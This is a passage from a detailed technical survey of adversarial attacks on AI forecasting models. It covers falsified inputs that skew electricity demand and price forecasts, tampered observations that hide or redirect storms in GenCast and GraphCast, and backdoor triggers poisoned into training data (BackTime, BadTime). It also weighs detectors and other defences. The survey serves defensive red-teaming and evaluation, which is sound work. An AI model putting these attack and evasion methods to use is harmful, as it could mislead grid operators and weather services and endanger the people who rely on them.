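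Targeted attacks also worked, especially when the target changed the whole forecast. On TimesFM, the white-box attack moved the forecast 58% of the way to an upside-down version of itself, and nearly 80% of the way to a target with a steady upward drift. When the target differed from the clean forecast in only a quarter of the forecast period, the attack moved it less than 30% of the way. This is some comfort to the utility in our example, because the trader wants to lower only the evening peak. On most other models, attempts to shift part of the forecast left it further from the target than making no change would have, which suggests a poor search more than a robust model.

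In *Fre-CW*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) steered the forecasts of two other models, PatchTST (a neural network) and DLinear (a linear model), towards values 10% above the real ones. They improved on projected gradient descent by also matching the frequencies in the target series, such as its daily cycle. On electricity data, the forecast's average distance from the target fell from 0.247 to 0.154 for PatchTST and from 0.255 to 0.151 for DLinear. The DLinear result shows that choosing a simpler model does not by itself protect a utility from these attacks.

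Zhang and colleagues also looked at what makes a model easier to attack. The points just before the forecast begins had the most influence. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable to gradient attacks, although the 200-million-parameter TimesFM did worse than the 500-million-parameter version, and size had no consistent effect on black-box attacks. When attackers could change half the readings, extending the input from 128 to 512 values raised the error under attack more than sevenfold. Part of this increase must come from attackers being able to change four times as many readings. In a later experiment on a different model, with inputs of 48 to 120 values, longer inputs weakened attacks. The effect of input length seems to depend on the model, so operators would have to test their own.

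### How small were the changes?

The scores in the table above are averages over sixteen attack budgets. The attacker could change 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the readings, each by up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the variance of the series. Most of these budgets are not small, although the paper attributes its results to "minimal perturbations".

If each series is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its variance is also 1. The smallest budget then allows changes of a quarter of a standard deviation to a quarter of the readings, and the largest allows changes of a full standard deviation to every reading. If a utility's hourly demand has a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, the largest budget would allow falsifying every hourly reading by up to 100 megawatts. Without scaling, the budget would depend on the units, because variance is in squared units. Switching from megawatts to kilowatts would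 make the permitted changes a thousand times larger relative to the data.

The study shows that the models differ greatly under equal budgets, but a utility can learn little from it about the effect of a 1% or 2% change.

There is little evidence on newer versions. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, ran black-box attacks on energy data with TimesFM-2.5, a later release. They measured each change by its squared size relative to the series' own squared variation, so 1 means a change as large as the series' ordinary ups and downs. On two of their three data sets, one attack changed the inputs by about 2.4 and 2.5, and the forecasts by 0.66 and 0.52. That is a large effect from a very large change, and it does not show whether the newer model is still sensitive to small ones. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of Chronos older than Chronos-2, which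 did best in the load-forecasting comparison by Kaljevic and colleagues.

*TS-Fault* (2026) gives more reason for concern, even though its test involved no attacker. It compared 21 forecasters on data with structural faults, which break patterns such as the daily cycle or the way several series move together. TimesFM had the lowest mean absolute error on clean data, but Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai had the three highest average errors on faulty data. Much as in the example of the averaging and trend models, accuracy on clean data did not mean robustness.

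### One reading, many forecasts

Most of these attacks would be hard to carry out on a live system, because successive forecasts share most of their inputs. If a model reads the last 96 hours and makes a new forecast every hour, the 8 o'clock reading appears in 96 different inputs. A standard attack treats each input separately, so it might raise the 8 o'clock reading by 2 for one forecast and lower it by 1 for the next. Someone who tampers with a meter cannot do that, because the utility stores one value for 8 o'clock and uses it in every forecast. Rewriting the stored value every hour would be easy to catch.

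Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require one fixed change per reading. Their method adds up the gradients from all the inputs in which a reading appears and then takes a step that suits them jointly. The attacker could change every reading by up to 10%. On road-traffic data with a model called TimesNet, the results were:

| How the attacker chose the changes | Increase in mean squared error |
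|---|---|
| Separately for each input, one gradient step | 86% |
| As above, but keeping one change per reading at random | 3.8% |
| Jointly, with one change per reading | 15.5% |

Attacks that treated each input separately mostly raised the error by 60% to 105%. Requiring consistency therefore removed most of the damage, and the new method restored only part of it. Across four models, the consistent attack raised the error by about 10% to 26% on average, depending on the data set. When Su and colleagues designed the changes on one model and applied them to another, as an outsider would have to, the average increase was only 2% to 8%.

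Even these figures may overstate what a real attacker could do. The method chooses a change for 8 o'clock using inputs that end as much as 95 hours later, and it measures errors against the values that actually followed. A real attacker would not have those inputs or values in time to make the change.

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) addresses this timing problem. Its attacker sees only recent data and decides at each moment whether to interfere, doing so less than 10% of the time. It attacks when the model's prediction interval, the range predicted for the next value, is wider than about 90% of recent ones, which often happens at peaks in demand. The paper calls these moments of high confidence, but a wide interval normally indicates uncertainty.

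In the main result, this attack produces an error up to 2.42 times as high as that of an attack that does not choose its moments. Each error covers only the steps under attack, and there is no measurement of the model's error on the same steps without an attack. Household demand is hard to predict at peaks anyway, so some of the difference may come from the timing rather than the interference. Running the model on the same steps without an attack would show whether it does.

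A trader who falsifies temperature forecasts has more freedom than someone who tampers with a meter. Weather services regularly update their forecasts, so a new false figure for 6 p.m. can differ from the previous one as long as the change looks like an ordinary revision.

### When a wrong forecast costs money

A load forecast that is too low can raise the cost of power and leave plants that are slow to start offline when people need them. If the grid operator then cannot buy enough power at short notice, it has to cut off some customers.

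The original study of attacks on load forecasts, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, simulated how the resulting errors affected the operator's decisions. The attacker knew what type of model the operator used but not its parameters, and either trained a substitute or estimated the gradient from queries. Changing the input temperatures by a few degrees raised operating costs and led to power cut-offs and to schedules that the power plants could not physically follow.

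In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), changing the input temperatures by at most 1 degree Fahrenheit (about half a degree Celsius) moved forecasts of Swiss electricity demand by more than 500 megawatts at some hours. With a limit of 5 degrees, errors exceeded 1,200 megawatts. Swiss demand averages roughly 7,000 megawatts, so even the smaller shift is well above the 3% that our trader needs. Real warming of half a degree would hardly change demand that much. The model probably had the same weakness as the trend model, with large weights that nearly cancel on ordinary data. Estimating the gradient from queries worked about as well as having full access to the model.

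Later work applies the idea to other decisions. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an operator that relies on a cloud forecaster while reconnecting customers after a blackout. Outsiders can also query the forecaster.

The most informative recent study, Kortmann and Cramer's *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), tests attacks on price forecasts instead of load forecasts. It simulates four factories that use electricity to make metals or chemicals and shift production to the hours when they expect power to be cheap. A neural network forecasts German prices from the previous day's prices and published forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. The attacker has full access to the neural network and falsifies these inputs.

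One attack simply made the price forecast as wrong as possible. The other, the mirror attack, tried to turn the day's price curve upside down. Measured by forecast error, the first was two to three times as strong, yet the mirror attack cost the factories far more. An example with three hourly prices shows why:

- The true prices are €40, €50 and €90, so the factory should run in the first hour.
- An attack that adds €30 to each forecast produces a large error, but the first hour still looks cheapest.
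- A mirrored forecast of €80, €70 and €30 has the right average and sends production to the most expensive hour.

However, a utility that buys power a day ahead will be short all day if its demand forecast is too low at every hour.

The losses were modest as long as the changes were small. Kortmann and Cramer judged by eye that a person might overlook changes of up to a tenth of a standard deviation. For November 2024, the mirror attack had these effects:

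| Factory | Savings from shifting production | Loss from changes of 0.1 standard deviations | Loss from changes of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |

Every factory kept more than 90% of its savings under the smaller changes, but under the larger ones the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run at a constant rate. Kortmann and Cramer point out that an attack designed around the factory's schedule might do more damage than their simple mirror. But few attackers would have full access to the network.

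### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand attacks. At each step of training, the developer finds the most damaging change to the inputs within a budget, then adjusts the model to reduce the error that remains under that change. For a linear model, this worst-case error is the clean error plus the permitted change times the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights. On the rising series from the start of this section, with changes of up to 2, the errors are:

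| Model | Clean error | Worst error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Trend | 1.2 | 6.4 |

Adversarial training would favour the averaging model, which performs better under attack but worse the rest of the time. Kortmann and Cramer cite two experiments on real forecasting models, one on solar forecasts and one on wind forecasts, in which adversarial training likewise made the model more robust but less accurate. A utility would have to accept less accurate forecasts every day to guard against an attack that may never happen. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) adds that adversarial training takes more computing and requires examples of attacks, which makes it impractical for large models that are expensive to retrain.

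Anomaly detection looks for suspicious inputs and leaves the forecaster unchanged. Some detectors forecast the next reading and raise an alarm if the actual reading is too far from the forecast. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using TimesFM this way, as a second check against attacks designed to fool a detector based on a model of the physical system. However, TimesFM forecasts each sensor separately, so it would not detect that two sensors that normally move together had stopped doing so. Shi and colleagues describe another approach, which makes forecasts from several shortened versions of the same input and checks whether they disagree.

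Shi and colleagues built a more elaborate detector. Six small models each examine a different kind of evidence, such as the statistics of the forecast or how well the forecaster predicts the latest part of its input, and a seventh combines their results. They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if the detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are real. The best version scored above 0.91 on every combination of data set and attack, but versions built around TimesFM fell to about 0.78 on some combinations. The anomaly detection that comes with TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster, never scored above 0.32.

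These scores may not hold up against a determined attacker. The detector learned from examples labelled as clean or attacked, and *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* warns that such detectors can miss unfamiliar kinds of attack. Both attacks in the test were existing methods, not designed to evade this detector. An attacker who knows how it works could add its alarm score to *g* and search for changes that move the forecast without raising an alarm.

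False alarms are another drawback. In one comparison, the best version wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean inputs. At that rate, a utility that checks one input an hour would get about 190 false alarms a year, even if nobody attacked it.

After an alarm, the utility still needs a forecast. Shi and colleagues smooth the suspicious input, using a similar stretch of the same customer's past data as a guide. This brought TimesFM's forecasts 9% to 45% closer to the clean ones. The smoothing made the forecast noticeably worse in 2.1% of the repaired cases, and in 9.7% when the input came from a rare event. A record cold evening, for example, can look like an attack because nothing in the customer's history resembles it, and smoothing away a real peak would harm the utility most on such an evening.

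Simple checks avoid some of these problems. Suppose the utility rejects any temperature that differs by more than 1 degree from a second weather service. The check will sometimes reject an unaltered forecast, and it doesn't show who caused a discrepancy. But unless the trader controls both services, he can falsify each temperature by only roughly 1 degree instead of 2, which in a linear model halves the largest error he can cause. The red team can repeat its search with the smaller limit and see whether the evening peak still falls by 3%.

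## Tampering with observations used by AI weather models

An AI weather model starts from a set of values describing the whole atmosphere. Most of these values are estimates, because no instrument measured them. Attackers can use the same gradient methods that work on demand forecasters, but a weather service's measurements go through several steps before they become model inputs.

### From observations to a grid

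Instruments observe the atmosphere at scattered places and times. GenCast and similar models need a value for every variable at every point of a regular grid, and data assimilation supplies it. The process starts from the "background", a short-range forecast for the same moment, and corrects it towards the observations, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. For one temperature and one thermometer, the rule is

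analysis = background + K × (observation − background), with K = b² / (b² + o²)

where *b* is the typical error of the background, *o* is the typical error of the thermometer, and the "analysis" is the value that goes into the grid.

- The background is 15 degrees, the thermometer reads 17, and both have a typical error of 1 degree. K is 0.5, so the analysis is 16.
- Nine more thermometers of the same quality read 15. Each of the eleven sources now has equal weight, and the analysis is 15 + 2/11, or about 15.2.

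A false reading therefore matters less when many accurate ones surround it. Quality control limits its effect further by rejecting readings too far from the background, so a false reading of 17 might pass but one of 30 would not.

Real systems solve this problem for the whole atmosphere at once. A common method, 4D-Var, searches for the starting state whose forecast over the next few hours best fits both the background and all the observations from those hours. Because wind, pressure and temperature depend on one another, one reading can change several variables at many grid points.

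### Attacking a model that starts from noise

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) describes how GenCast refines noise into the change from the current state. In each round, a neural network estimates the change without noise, and the model uses this estimate to remove some of the noise. After about twenty rounds, the model adds the result to the current state to produce the forecast.

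A two-day forecast repeats this four times, for a total of about 80 sequential passes through the network. To compute a gradient, an attacker has to work backwards through all of them, and repeat the process after each small adjustment to the input. The attacker also doesn't know which random noise the operator's computer will draw, so the false input has to work for most draws.

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) avoids this problem by using an approximation of GenCast that needs less computation. The approximation divides the rounds of noise removal into a few groups and uses one representative round from each. Using two groups reduces the 80 passes to 8. The approximate forecast is less accurate, but the attacker only needs its gradient to point in roughly the right direction, and can run the full model afterwards to check whether the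 attack worked. When Ueyama and colleagues reran this attack for forecasts one step ahead, it took 14 seconds per event.

### False storms and hidden storms

Imgrund and colleagues tested the attack on 100 populated places, using weather data from 2022. They had full access to the published model, changed the input to falsify the forecast for two days later, and ran GenCast as an ensemble of five forecasts.

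The attack produced false forecasts of extreme wind, heat and rain. In two case studies, it concealed Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in 2020, and shifted the forecast track of Hurricane Katrina. The detection tests caught fewer than 3.1% of the attacks.

Five forecasts are rather few for judging whether an attack has removed a storm from the ensemble. Suppose the storm still appears in 3 of 50 runs after the attack. Five runs chosen at random from those 50 would include no storm almost three times in four. But 3 in 50 is 6%, still above the 5% threshold for sending out relief supplies in the heatwave example from Price and colleagues. A red team that wants to know whether an attack would change a decision needs an ensemble as large as the operator's.

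Ueyama and colleagues have since tested the attack on all 219 events of 2022 that met their definition of extreme rainfall. They wanted to find ways of weakening real storms and used the attack as a comparison. The attack removed an average of 95% of the forecast rain in the target areas, even though they restricted it to changing temperature and wind.

In some cases, however, the rain vanished almost completely without increasing anywhere nearby, which is physically unrealistic. The largest changes were also high in the atmosphere, whereas this kind of rain mostly forms lower down. Ueyama and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits quirks of GenCast rather than finding a state of the atmosphere that would really have stayed dry. When they gave the same false inputs to GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, the rain decreased in cases from India and Brazil but not by enough in one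 from Japan.

### What "0.1% of measurements" means

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast by adding noise to the finished grid, after assimilation. They capped the noise at 0.25% relative to the background error, which is the error already present in the short-range forecast. The attack is best known for the claim that it changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, about as much as tampering with one weather satellite. However, the experiments did not alter one reading in a thousand and leave the rest unchanged, and the number of satellites an attacker would need is a separate estimate.

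Even the 0.25% may be easy to misread. Ueyama and colleagues took their limit from the original computer code, where it is 0.07 in normalised units. The two figures fit together if 0.25% is the increase in total noise:

- The ordinary error has a standard deviation of 1.
- The attacker adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.07.
- The total is √(1² + 0.07²), or about 1.0025, an increase of 0.25%.

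If this interpretation is right, the false noise is about 7% as large as the ordinary error. Where the grid is typically wrong by 1 degree, the attacker would typically change it by 0.07 degrees.

That is still very little, but it is an average over the whole globe. In the rerun, at least, the limit applied to each variable's standard deviation across the map, so an attacker could concentrate the changes in 1% of the map and make them ten times as large there, or 0.7 degrees in this example. A red team should therefore report the largest local change as well as the global average.

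### Pulling a forecast towards a chosen target

Researchers had found similar weaknesses in older models. *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (2024) describes a gradient attack on FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. Changing the inputs by about 5% seriously degraded the forecast, while random noise of the same size did not. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), the model's successor also withstood random noise well and kept producing accurate hurricane tracks.

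In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make an attack on FourCastNet harder to notice. They had full access to the model and used the weather expected 120 hours ahead as a false target for its 24-hour forecast. Without any limits, their attack moved the temperature forecast closer to that target than to the true weather.

The researchers then added four restrictions in a method called WAAPO. The attacker may change only certain variables, such as temperature, and only within a chosen region, such as South America. The method also penalises extreme values and abrupt differences between neighbouring points. Without the penalty on abrupt differences, the false data formed a visible patch on the map. With all four restrictions, the attack still changed the forecast substantially within the chosen region.

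However, WAAPO's penalty on extreme values applies to the temperature itself, not to the size of the change. A forecaster might find 30 degrees plausible in Brazil, but not if every nearby station reported 22. WAAPO therefore shows that an attack can be local and smooth, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would pass a comparison with other observations.

### How far can an attacker move a cyclone?

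In *FABLE* (2025), Deng, Galib and colleagues steered forecasts at selected places towards chosen values. An attacker may find it more useful to choose a storm's predicted path. A later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025), presents a method for this called Cyc-Attack.

GraphCast forecasts wind, pressure and other variables but doesn't output cyclone tracks. A separate program, TempestExtremes, searches the forecast for places with low pressure and a warm core, then links them into a track if they meet conditions such as a minimum wind speed. These fixed rules don't provide a gradient, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the program and computed gradients through that network.

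Cyclone forecasts are also hard to manipulate because cyclones occupy less than 0.01% of the map at any moment. Ordinary attacks tended to scatter false storms across the globe or leave the original storm in place. To avoid this, Cyc-Attack makes the target slightly larger and discourages changes far from the old and new tracks.

The researchers attacked forecasts of ten major cyclones in two ways. When they altered GraphCast's finished forecast before TempestExtremes processed it, 75% of the target tracks appeared. When they altered only the two weather states that GraphCast takes as input, 65% appeared, compared with 4% for the best rival method. A target track counted as appearing if at least half its positions lay within 2 degrees, or about 220 kilometres, of the forecast track.

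The second version is closer to tampering with observations, and much harder. GraphCast produces 38 forecast steps from two starting states, so the attacker has little control over the later ones. Deng and colleagues explored this limit with Hurricane Zeta, which formed in 2020. They could remove Zeta from the forecast entirely, but had less success in sending it somewhere else:

| Average distance from original track to target | Target positions hit exactly | Target counted as reached |
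|---|---|---|
| 755 km | 0% | No |
| 480 km | 40% | No |
| 240 km | 40% | Yes |
| 180 km | 50% | Yes |

For the farthest target, the original storm disappeared but no new one formed along the chosen path. The two successes are also less impressive than they look, because the permitted error of 220 kilometres is about as large as the shift itself. The original track might have passed much of the test without any attack.

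Zeta is only one storm, and for others the attack reached some more distant targets. Still, a shift of 240 kilometres is smaller than many ordinary forecast errors. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports average five-day track errors across twelve Pacific storms of 272 kilometres for the AI model FuXi and 382 kilometres for ECMWF's conventional model. Emergency planners already allow for errors of this size. Hiding a storm would probably do more harm, and for Zeta it was also easier.

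The attack on the starting states could change each value by up to three standard deviations. Deng and colleagues report that most altered values stayed within the range they had seen in data on 285 cyclones, and that one variable, geopotential, slightly exceeded it. In metres, however, the excess is large. The height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level, reached roughly 6,460 metres in the false inputs, about 430 metres above the highest value in the cyclone data. A simple range check would catch that. Deng and colleagues think a stricter limit on the changes would fix the problem, but it would also leave the attacker less able to move the forecast storm.

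### From the grid back to the instruments

The GenCast attack, WAAPO and the second version of Cyc-Attack all change the finished grid. An attacker who had broken into a weather service's computers could do the same. One who controlled only a satellite would instead have to find false readings that pass quality control and that assimilation turns into the desired pattern.

In the example with ten thermometers, the attacker has to falsify one reading by 1.1 degrees to move the grid by 0.1. Quality control might well accept an error of that size. It is harder to produce a detailed pattern of wind and temperature at many heights with an instrument that measures something else, usually radiation. Imgrund and colleagues' comparison with a single satellite gives a sense of scale, but their experiment doesn't show that one satellite would be enough.

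The necessary calculation is possible at least on a small scale. *An Optimization Framework to Improve 4D-Var Data Assimilation System Performance* (2013) describes a test in which researchers adjusted faulty readings until 4D-Var produced a more accurate grid. An attacker would instead alter good readings to produce a chosen false grid. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on a full-size assimilation system.

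Timing is another obstacle for a real attacker, who has to send the false readings before the weather service has assembled the grid and so must work from their own estimate of it. In an experiment on past weather, the researcher already has the finished grid and can compute the best change to it.

Some of this protection may disappear if models forecast directly from observations, without data assimilation. Mahendran and colleagues describe an ECMWF project to do this, which they discuss as a way to find out which instruments improve a forecast. But a model that lets its operator trace a forecast back to individual readings would let an attacker do the same, and the attacker would no longer need to compute anything through 4D-Var.

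Arif and colleagues recount that intruders compromised four websites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in 2014, and that the agency's satellite images were temporarily unavailable. The breach shows that somebody was willing and able to break into a weather agency, but disrupting a data feed is far easier than sending believable false data through it.

### Are physics-based models safer?

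Mahendran and colleagues accept that an attacker could in principle mislead a conventional model too. They argue that the cost and time needed to find the right false inputs make this infeasible, whereas AI models come with software that computes gradients automatically.

Newer work casts doubt on this argument. Pu and colleagues were studying how forecast errors grow, but they solved almost the same problem an attacker would. They used FuXi to find the change in the starting state that would most disturb a typhoon forecast five days later, limiting its size to roughly the error that a weather service's analysis normally contains. Then they put the same change into WRF, a widely used physics-based model.

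Both models had originally forecast Typhoon Chanthu's track to within 100 kilometres. The change shifted both forecast tracks by more than 1,400 kilometres by the fifth day. Random changes of the same size had less effect on both models. An attacker could therefore run the computationally intensive search on an AI model and use the result against a physics-based one.

The argument that these attacks require too much computation has another weakness. Pu and colleagues note that ECMWF's conventional ensemble already finds fast-growing changes with a related method, which uses a linear approximation that works for short forecasts. The calculation is demanding, but at least one weather centre does it routinely.

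These results don't show that one false instrument could redirect a typhoon, because the changes for Chanthu extended more than 2,000 kilometres from the storm, as far as western China. When the researchers allowed only a quarter of the energy, making the changes about half as large, the track moved by less than 400 kilometres. They also looked for the largest disturbance rather than trying to send the storm to a chosen place, which Cyc-Attack found much harder.

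Physics-based weather models are more sensitive than AI models to tiny random errors, which grow extremely fast at first in a physics-based model. This is known as the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that standard AI weather models lack it, which they attribute to training data that leave out small and fast processes. Both kinds of model behaved similarly when the random errors were larger, so it would be wrong to describe AI models as generally more fragile. The particular weakness of AI models is that anyone can download one and search for the worst input with little computing power.

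### Two kinds of successful attack

The false inputs for Chanthu worked in two very different models, while the rain attack on GenCast carried over only partly to GraphCast. One likely reason is that the Chanthu changes exploit a real sensitivity of the atmosphere. If the air had been slightly different that day, the typhoon probably would have gone elsewhere, and a good model should predict that. The rain attack seems to rely more on GenCast's own errors.

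*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) describes experiments that adjusted GraphCast's starting state to improve its forecasts. The method uses the same mathematics as an attack. The adjustments reduced GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average. In Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the same adjustments never reduced the average error by more than 21%, so much of the benefit was specific to GraphCast.

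A weather service could therefore defend itself by running a second, different model from the same grid and investigating large disagreements. Mahendran and colleagues also recommend combining several models, since an attacker may not find a change that corrupts all their forecasts without exceeding the level of natural noise. But an attacker who knew which models the service compared could search for changes that affect all of them. When Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, the gap between the two improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. And where the atmosphere really is sensitive to such changes, false data will make every good model's forecast wrong, so only better protection of the data will help.

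The same distinction explains why adversarial training is poorly suited to weather models. A small change in the weather can decide whether a storm forms, so a small change in the observations should sometimes change the forecast a lot. Mahendran and colleagues warn that adversarial training could make forecasts worse, and would use it only where a model reacts strongly to a change that should not matter.

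### Catching false data

A weather service can also look for suspicious inputs. Mahendran and colleagues suggest testing whether the data's overall statistics have shifted, and comparing each station's readings with those of its neighbours and with the previous state of the atmosphere.

Detection rates depend heavily on the detector, so the rate of under 3.1% for the GenCast attack may not hold for other detectors. Deng and colleagues first used a detector trained only on normal data. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean inputs, it caught three of their ten attacks. They then adjusted the detector to give more weight to the variables that nine of the attacks had disturbed most, and tested it on the tenth. When they repeated this for each storm, the detector caught eight of the ten attacks.

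The improved detector raised no false alarms, but the test included only ten clean inputs. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, a service that makes four forecasts a day would investigate about 73 false alarms a year. At the strictest threshold, meant to flag 1% of clean inputs, neither version of the detector caught any attacks. The detector had also been trained on the same attack method used in the test, so it might miss others.

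### Should weather services wait?

Imgrund and colleagues, who attacked GenCast, advise against large-scale deployment of AI weather models until operators can trust their data sources. Mahendran and colleagues, whose white paper ECMWF published in February 2026, instead recommend continuing to use the models, with monitoring and ordinary computer security. They point out that nobody has observed such an attack in operation. The white paper's assessment is not entirely independent, because ECMWF runs an AI model and its staff reviewed the paper.

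The attack results make the case for waiting look stronger than it is. Researchers have shown that small changes to the grid can create or hide extreme weather in a forecast, but they have not shown that an outsider can produce those changes through real instruments. Going back to physics-based models would not remove the danger, because they depend on the same observations, and the Chanthu experiment shows that the same false data can mislead them. Waiting would also mean less accurate forecasts in the meantime. But Imgrund and colleagues are right that trust in the data matters most, whichever kind of model a service uses.

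A weather service could settle much of this dispute with a test that outsiders can't easily run. A red team working on a copy of the service's system could falsify one satellite's readings before quality control, run the usual assimilation, and measure how much of the intended change reaches the grid. The team could then repeat the test with two satellites, or with a group of weather stations, until the forecast for a chosen city changed enough to trigger or cancel a warning.

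## Hiding a trigger in the training data

An attacker who can alter a model's training data can build in a weakness instead of looking for one in the finished model. Such a weakness, called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that the model learns from the poisoned data. It appears only when the input contains a set pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise, the model forecasts normally.

### A false drop in ten readings

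An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small mark to some training pictures and changing their labels. A forecasting model has no separate labels, because it learns to predict each stretch of a time series from the stretch before it. The attacker therefore has to insert the trigger into the series and change the values that follow it to the false ones the model should learn to predict.

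Suppose a utility's archive contains ten hourly readings of demand, and an attacker changes five of them:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100 | 101 | 99 | 100 | 101 | 100 | 99 | 101 | 100 | 100 |
| Poisoned | 100 | 101 | 99 | 100 | 102 | 98 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 100 |

The trigger is the wobble in hours 5 and 6, when the readings are 2 above and then 2 below the reading for hour 4. A false drop follows in hours 7 to 9. If the same wobble and drop appear together in enough places, the model learns to forecast a drop after every such wobble. After deployment, the attacker still has to change live inputs, but the change is short and they know its effect in advance.

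*BackTime* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind on models that forecast several related series together. It also describes two further differences from attacks on classifiers. The attacker must choose the trigger before the hours in which it will appear, so the trigger can depend only on earlier readings. The false drop must also look plausible, because it stays in the archive with the trigger.

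Training also cuts the series into overlapping windows, and many of these contain only part of the planted pattern. If the model reads four hours and forecasts three, the example produces these windows, among others:

- Hours 3–6 as input and 7–9 as the answer contain the whole trigger and the whole drop.
- Hours 4–7 as input and 8–10 as the answer contain the whole trigger but only two thirds of the drop.
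- Hours 2–5 as input and 6–8 as the answer contain half the trigger.

BackTime designs its trigger using only windows that contain the complete trigger, and it weights each window by how much of the false pattern its answer contains.

### How BackTime poisons an archive

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five data sets, including traffic counts from 358 road sensors in California. The models use an hour of five-minute counts to forecast the next hour, so the input and the forecast each have 12 steps.

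The attacker first trains an ordinary model on clean data and picks the 3% of moments where its forecasts are worst, because backdoors were easiest to implant there in a preliminary experiment. At each of these moments, on 30% of the sensors, the attacker overwrites the previous four readings with the trigger and the next seven with the target pattern, such as a cone. Both start from the last untouched reading, as in the ten-hour example.

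The trigger varies from place to place. A small neural network computes it from the readings just before the trigger and from the similarities between sensors, since a trigger that works on one road often works on a similar one. The attacker alternates between training this network and training a stand-in forecaster, so the trigger improves as the forecaster learns. A hard limit keeps the trigger small, and a penalty makes its ups and downs cancel out so that it resembles ordinary noise.

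The 3% figure understates the poisoning, because each chosen moment changes 11 readings in a row. If none of these stretches overlapped, the attacker would alter a third of all time steps and, with 30% of the sensors, about a tenth of all readings. Overlaps reduce this share, and the attack also worked with half as many moments, but the attacker still needs write access to a sizeable part of the archive.

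On the California data, the averages over three models were:

| Training data | Error on clean inputs | Distance from the target pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.3 | 35.6 (without a trigger) |
| Poisoned with one fixed random trigger | 18.1 | 22.0 |
| Poisoned by BackTime | 18.2 | 17.5 |

With the trigger present, BackTime's forecasts were about as close to the false pattern as they normally are to the truth. On the other four data sets, the distance from the false pattern fell by between 44% and 84%. The random trigger may be more worrying, because it had three quarters of BackTime's effect without any optimisation.

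Lin and colleagues also ran two anomaly detectors on the poisoned data and got AUCs of 0.50 to 0.65. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned point as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) later ran the same detectors against BackTime on other data. On three data sets from electricity transformers, the AUC was between 0.60 and 0.80, but at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean data, the detectors caught at most about 13% of the poisoned data.

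### Longer forecasts and delayed effects

BackTime had little effect when Xiang and colleagues tried it on 96-step forecasts. The influence of a short trigger fades over a long forecast, and the false pattern makes up too little of the training data for the model to learn it reliably.

The BadTime attack splits the trigger between two variables, placing each piece at the delay at which that variable is most closely related to the target. Temperature, for example, can affect electricity demand several hours later. BadTime poisons some stretches of training data that already resemble the target pattern and others that look nothing like it, so that only the trigger explains why the pattern follows. It also gives the poisoned examples extra weight during training.

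Across 42 combinations of model and data set, the average distance from the target pattern was 0.72 for clean models, 0.67 under BackTime and 0.29 under BadTime. Error on clean inputs rose by only 0.7%. The attack also works, though less well, on forecasts of 720 steps (30 days of hourly data). In a test on one model, it cut the distance by 57% at 96 steps and by 47% at 720.

BadTime's attacker needs control of the training process as well as the data. Xiang and colleagues imagine the attacker as an outside company to which the victim sends its data for training. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences, argues that this is less realistic than BackTime's assumptions, and that BadTime also assumes control over all input variables, which in practice usually come from many separate sources. The second objection doesn't apply to the current version of BadTime, whose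 attacker writes the trigger into only two variables, but the first still does. A utility that trains its own models faces little risk from such an attacker, but one that hires a contractor could inspect its own archive and find nothing, because the poison would exist only in the contractor's copy.

Another restriction of BackTime is that its false pattern begins immediately after the trigger, and at the same moment in every variable. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with a "temporally decoupled" attack, which builds a delay into the trigger that can differ between variables. In their example, an attacker triggers a traffic forecaster at about 18:00 so that it predicts congestion on the main highway an hour later and around metro stations two and a half hours later. The trader who wants a low forecast for the evening peak could also use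 a delay, by putting the trigger in the afternoon's readings.

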